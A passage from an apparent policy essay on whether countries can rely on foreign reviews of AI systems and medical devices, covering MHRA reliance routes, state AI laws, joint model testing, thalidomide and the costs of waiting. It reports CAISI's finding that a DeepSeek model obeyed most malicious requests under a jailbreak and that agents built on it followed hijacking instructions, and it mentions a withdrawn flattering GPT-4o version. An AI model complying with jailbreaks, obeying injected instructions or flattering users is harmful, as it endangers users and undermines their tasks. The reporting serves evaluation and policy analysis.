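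Britain plans a separate reliance route for devices cleared by the FDA. MHRA's *Patients to benefit as UK and US regulators forge new collaboration*, from October 2025, said the route would open in 2027. The draft regulations of May 2026 also cover devices from Canada and Australia, but Hogan Lovells expects, in *UK Medical Devices Reform*, that the route will open only in mid-2028. A manufacturer would obtain a Certificate of International Reliance instead of the usual British mark. The device would still have to meet some British requirements, such as labels in English, and the MHRA would set criteria and conditions for eligibility, according to Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*.

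The MHRA originally meant to exclude software cleared through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, but it dropped the exclusion in July 2025 (Burges Salmon's *MHRA confirms international reliance routes*). Under 510(k), the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold in the United States. Most American AI devices have reached the market this way, so the exclusion would have made the route nearly useless for AI. Without the exclusion, though, Britain may accept a product based on an FDA clearance that itself relied on the product's similarity to an older one.

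The route depends on American clearance, but the published plans don't seem to require any period of American use. A device could therefore get its British certificate before any American hospital had used it.

Software updates could also make the British and American versions of a device differ. Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* explains that Britain plans to let makers agree future changes with an assessment body in advance and then install them without recertification. The FDA has a similar procedure, but it may agree to different changes than the British body does.

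### American laws and government tests

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state. One clause lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead, if the state has designated that rule as equivalent or stricter. The law has no such clause for foreign rules, although developers must explain how their plans incorporate international standards. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and incident reports. Neither state approves models before release, so neither makes a decision at that stage that could take a model's record abroad into account.

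Governments have gone further in testing models together. The American and British AI institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1. Institutes from several countries have since run joint exercises, including the one conducted in ten languages. Joint testing is closest to the pathway in which WHO's reviewers work together from the start. Companies that follow the EU code must take account of findings from the institutes' international network if the AI Office endorses the network for that purpose.

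The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested DeepSeek's models on its own in 2025. Millions of people had been using them for months, but CAISI did not base its conclusions on that record. It downloaded the models, ran them on its own computers and compared them with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task.

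A local test like this can measure common failures within weeks, and a country can run it without help from the maker or a foreign regulator. CAISI could do it because DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. CAISI tested the downloaded versions, which lack any filters DeepSeek adds to its own app, so the results are better evidence about products that other companies build on the models than about DeepSeek's app.

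CAISI's choice of comparison was also political. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The 94% figure may still be right, but a third country would have more reason to trust it if a Chinese or neutral institute had repeated the test.

### The case for and against more reliance

Supporters of more reliance point first to a shortage of people who can assess AI. When the European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in 2025, it cited delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies. If the EU struggles to fill these roles, a small country will struggle more. Reviewers who repeat a good foreign test also have less time to examine something new. The MHRA made a similar argument in July 2025, when it proposed to focus its domestic route on technologies that nobody else had approved, including AI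 medical devices.

The argument is strongest for tests of what a model can do. A model that can explain to users in A how to make a pathogen can explain it to users in B, and few countries have the specialists or the secret information needed to test this. The argument is much weaker for a test of whether the model gives correct drug doses in B's language. B could accept A's pathogen test result and run the dosing test itself, since both tests are separate from the decision to permit sale.

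Critics reply that AI lacks the agreed standards that make borrowing work in other fields. Two competent laboratories will get nearly the same figure for a router's signal strength, but two AI laboratories can get quite different results from the same model if one gives it better tools or tries harder to get round its refusals. Rao and colleagues found that agreed methods for monitoring released systems barely exist either. A foreign certificate might therefore mean something different depending on which country issued it.

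Some foreign reviewers may also be weak, and companies can seek them out. If one approval lets a company sell in 27 markets, it has good reason to apply wherever the review is quickest. Accepting another country's decision also means repeating its mistakes. Suppose each competent reviewer has an 80% chance of catching a serious fault. One reviewer misses it 20% of the time, and two independent reviewers both miss it only 4% of the time. If the second accepts the first's decision, the chance of missing it stays at 20%. But a second review adds little if both reviewers depend on the same tests from the company, which is a reason to have scarce staff run a different test instead of repeating the whole assessment.

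The last objection is that a country could lose control of what its people use. Reliance avoids this legally, because B makes its own decision and can reverse it. But B also needs enough experts to recognize when it should, and a regulator that did no assessments of its own for ten years might have none left.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in August 2023, proposes dealing with weak reviewers through an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies or models. The organisation would agree minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each country's rules and enforcement met them. Member countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions the specialised chips that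 AI needs.

The idea draws on existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee air safety. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with poor controls, and banks scrutinize customers there more closely. Both bodies examine how a government supervises its airlines or banks, and leave checks on individual companies to that government.

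Certification would show B whether A's regulator is competent and enforces its rules. If the standards covered monitoring, it could also help B judge how many harms A would have detected. It wouldn't show whether the assistant works in B's language or whether the maker has changed the model since A reviewed it, so B would still need local tests.

The plan also needs countries to agree on standards, and its penalties would tempt them to certify friends and exclude rivals. The FCC's treatment of testing laboratories shows how easily this could happen. Certification would work best if both China and the United States took part, but neither is likely to accept foreign inspectors readily.

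No such organisation exists yet. The United Nations created a scientific panel and an annual dialogue on AI in August 2025, but neither certifies regulators. The EU code gives certified countries no special treatment, though one of Trager's co-authors, Anka Reuel, became a vice-chair of a working group that drafted it. Britain has done something similar on a small scale. According to McDermott, the MHRA has named the United States, Canada, the EU and Australia as having comparable systems for medical devices. Each country can draw up such a list without a treaty, but it then has to judge every foreign system itself.

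### What waiting can teach

A regulator that doubts a foreign record can also wait for a longer one. Waiting has risks and benefits, and thalidomide is the best-known case for waiting.

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was insufficient and kept asking for more. Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* that linked the drug to nerve damage, and she began asking what it might do to a fetus. That November doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug with severe birth defects, and Grünenthal withdrew it. More than 10,000 babies were affected worldwide. The FDA knew of 17 in the United States, where Merrell had handed out tablets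 for trials before any approval.

When Merrell applied, Germans had been taking the drug for almost three years without anyone publicly identifying the danger, so a regulator that only counted years of sales would probably have approved it. Kelsey learned from experience abroad because she looked for signs of harm and asked the company specific questions. Waiting gave foreign doctors another 14 months to find the cause.

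The opposing argument became known as the *drug lag*. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the two countries and found that many useful medicines had reached British patients years before American ones. He estimated that practolol, a British heart drug, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. But British doctors discovered that practolol could damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The American delay spared people those injuries, but it also did harm, because later trials confirmed that similar drugs save lives after a heart attack.

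Regulators tend to face more blame for approving a product too early than for approving it too late, because the victims of a bad approval are easier to find than the victims of a delay. A mother whose child was harmed by thalidomide could name the drug, but nobody can identify the Americans who would have avoided skin cancer if bemotrizinol had not taken 21 years to reach them.

For AI, a short delay is often enough to learn most of what can be learned by waiting. If B had received each ChatGPT update a week after A, it would have avoided the flattering version of GPT-4o, because OpenAI withdrew it within days. A nine-month delay is poorly suited to many harms, since it is much longer than B needs to detect the common ones and far too short to detect the rare ones. It would also leave B several models behind, possibly using software with faults the maker had already fixed elsewhere.

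A longer delay can be worthwhile if B is waiting for something specific, such as the results of a trial in A that ends in March. B should settle in advance which results would change its decision, because if none would, waiting only delays the benefits.

### If every country waits

Waiting to learn from others works only if somebody else goes first. Suppose a product has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing each country that uses it a benefit of 10 a year. It has a 20% chance of being dangerous and doing the first country harm of 50 before people notice and withdraw it after a year. The first country's expected result that year is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50, a loss of 2. Every country can use the product for the next two years if it proves safe, which adds 0.8 × 20, or 16, to each country's expected benefit.

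| What a country does | Expected gain over three years |
|---|---|
| Goes first | 14 |
| Waits while another country goes first | 16 |
| Waits while every other country also waits | 0 |

Each country would rather go first than have nobody go, but would prefer another country to go first. This is *free riding*, because the countries that wait use evidence they didn't help produce. A group of ten countries gains 158 in total if one goes first, and nothing if they all wait. The nine that waited could each pay the first country 0.2, which would leave all ten with 15.8 each.

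In practice, B could help pay for A's monitoring. This would be useful even if A were going to release the product anyway. That is usually the case for AI, because American companies launch at home without needing approval. Good evidence from the first release is more likely to be missing than the release itself. A pays the full cost of following up users, while other countries share the benefit, so A has reason to do too little of it. In the example, the other nine countries avoid the loss of 50 only because the first one notices the harm.

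The people in A also bear a risk on behalf of people elsewhere, and they may not have agreed to it. A company could make this worse by launching where regulators are weakest, because people there would have the least protection and harm to them might go unrecorded. A rich country that waited for evidence from such a launch would then learn little from the risk that poorer people had borne.

### AI products that reached the EU late

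The EU has received several AI products months after the United States:

| Product | First American release | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Claude's website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
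| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

None of these delays seems to have come from a safety regulator waiting for American results. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection authority said it had not received enough information. Before the launch, Google told users more about how it handled their data, gave them more control and promised the authority a report after three months. Europe gained from that delay by asking about privacy rather than by studying what had happened to Americans who used Bard.

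Meta paused its plans in June 2024 after the same authority asked it to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta AI arrived the following year, at first with only text chat. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. Tesla's driving software, which also reached Europe years late, is the main exception, because the Dutch authority spent 18 months testing it.

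European researchers could have used the 18-month delay to measure, for example, how often teenagers sought advice from chatbots before Meta put one into WhatsApp, and to compare the results with those for American teenagers who already had it. The comparison would have been imperfect, since Europeans could use ChatGPT throughout. No European authority appears to have published such a study, and researchers could no longer collect the "before" figures once the product had launched in Europe.
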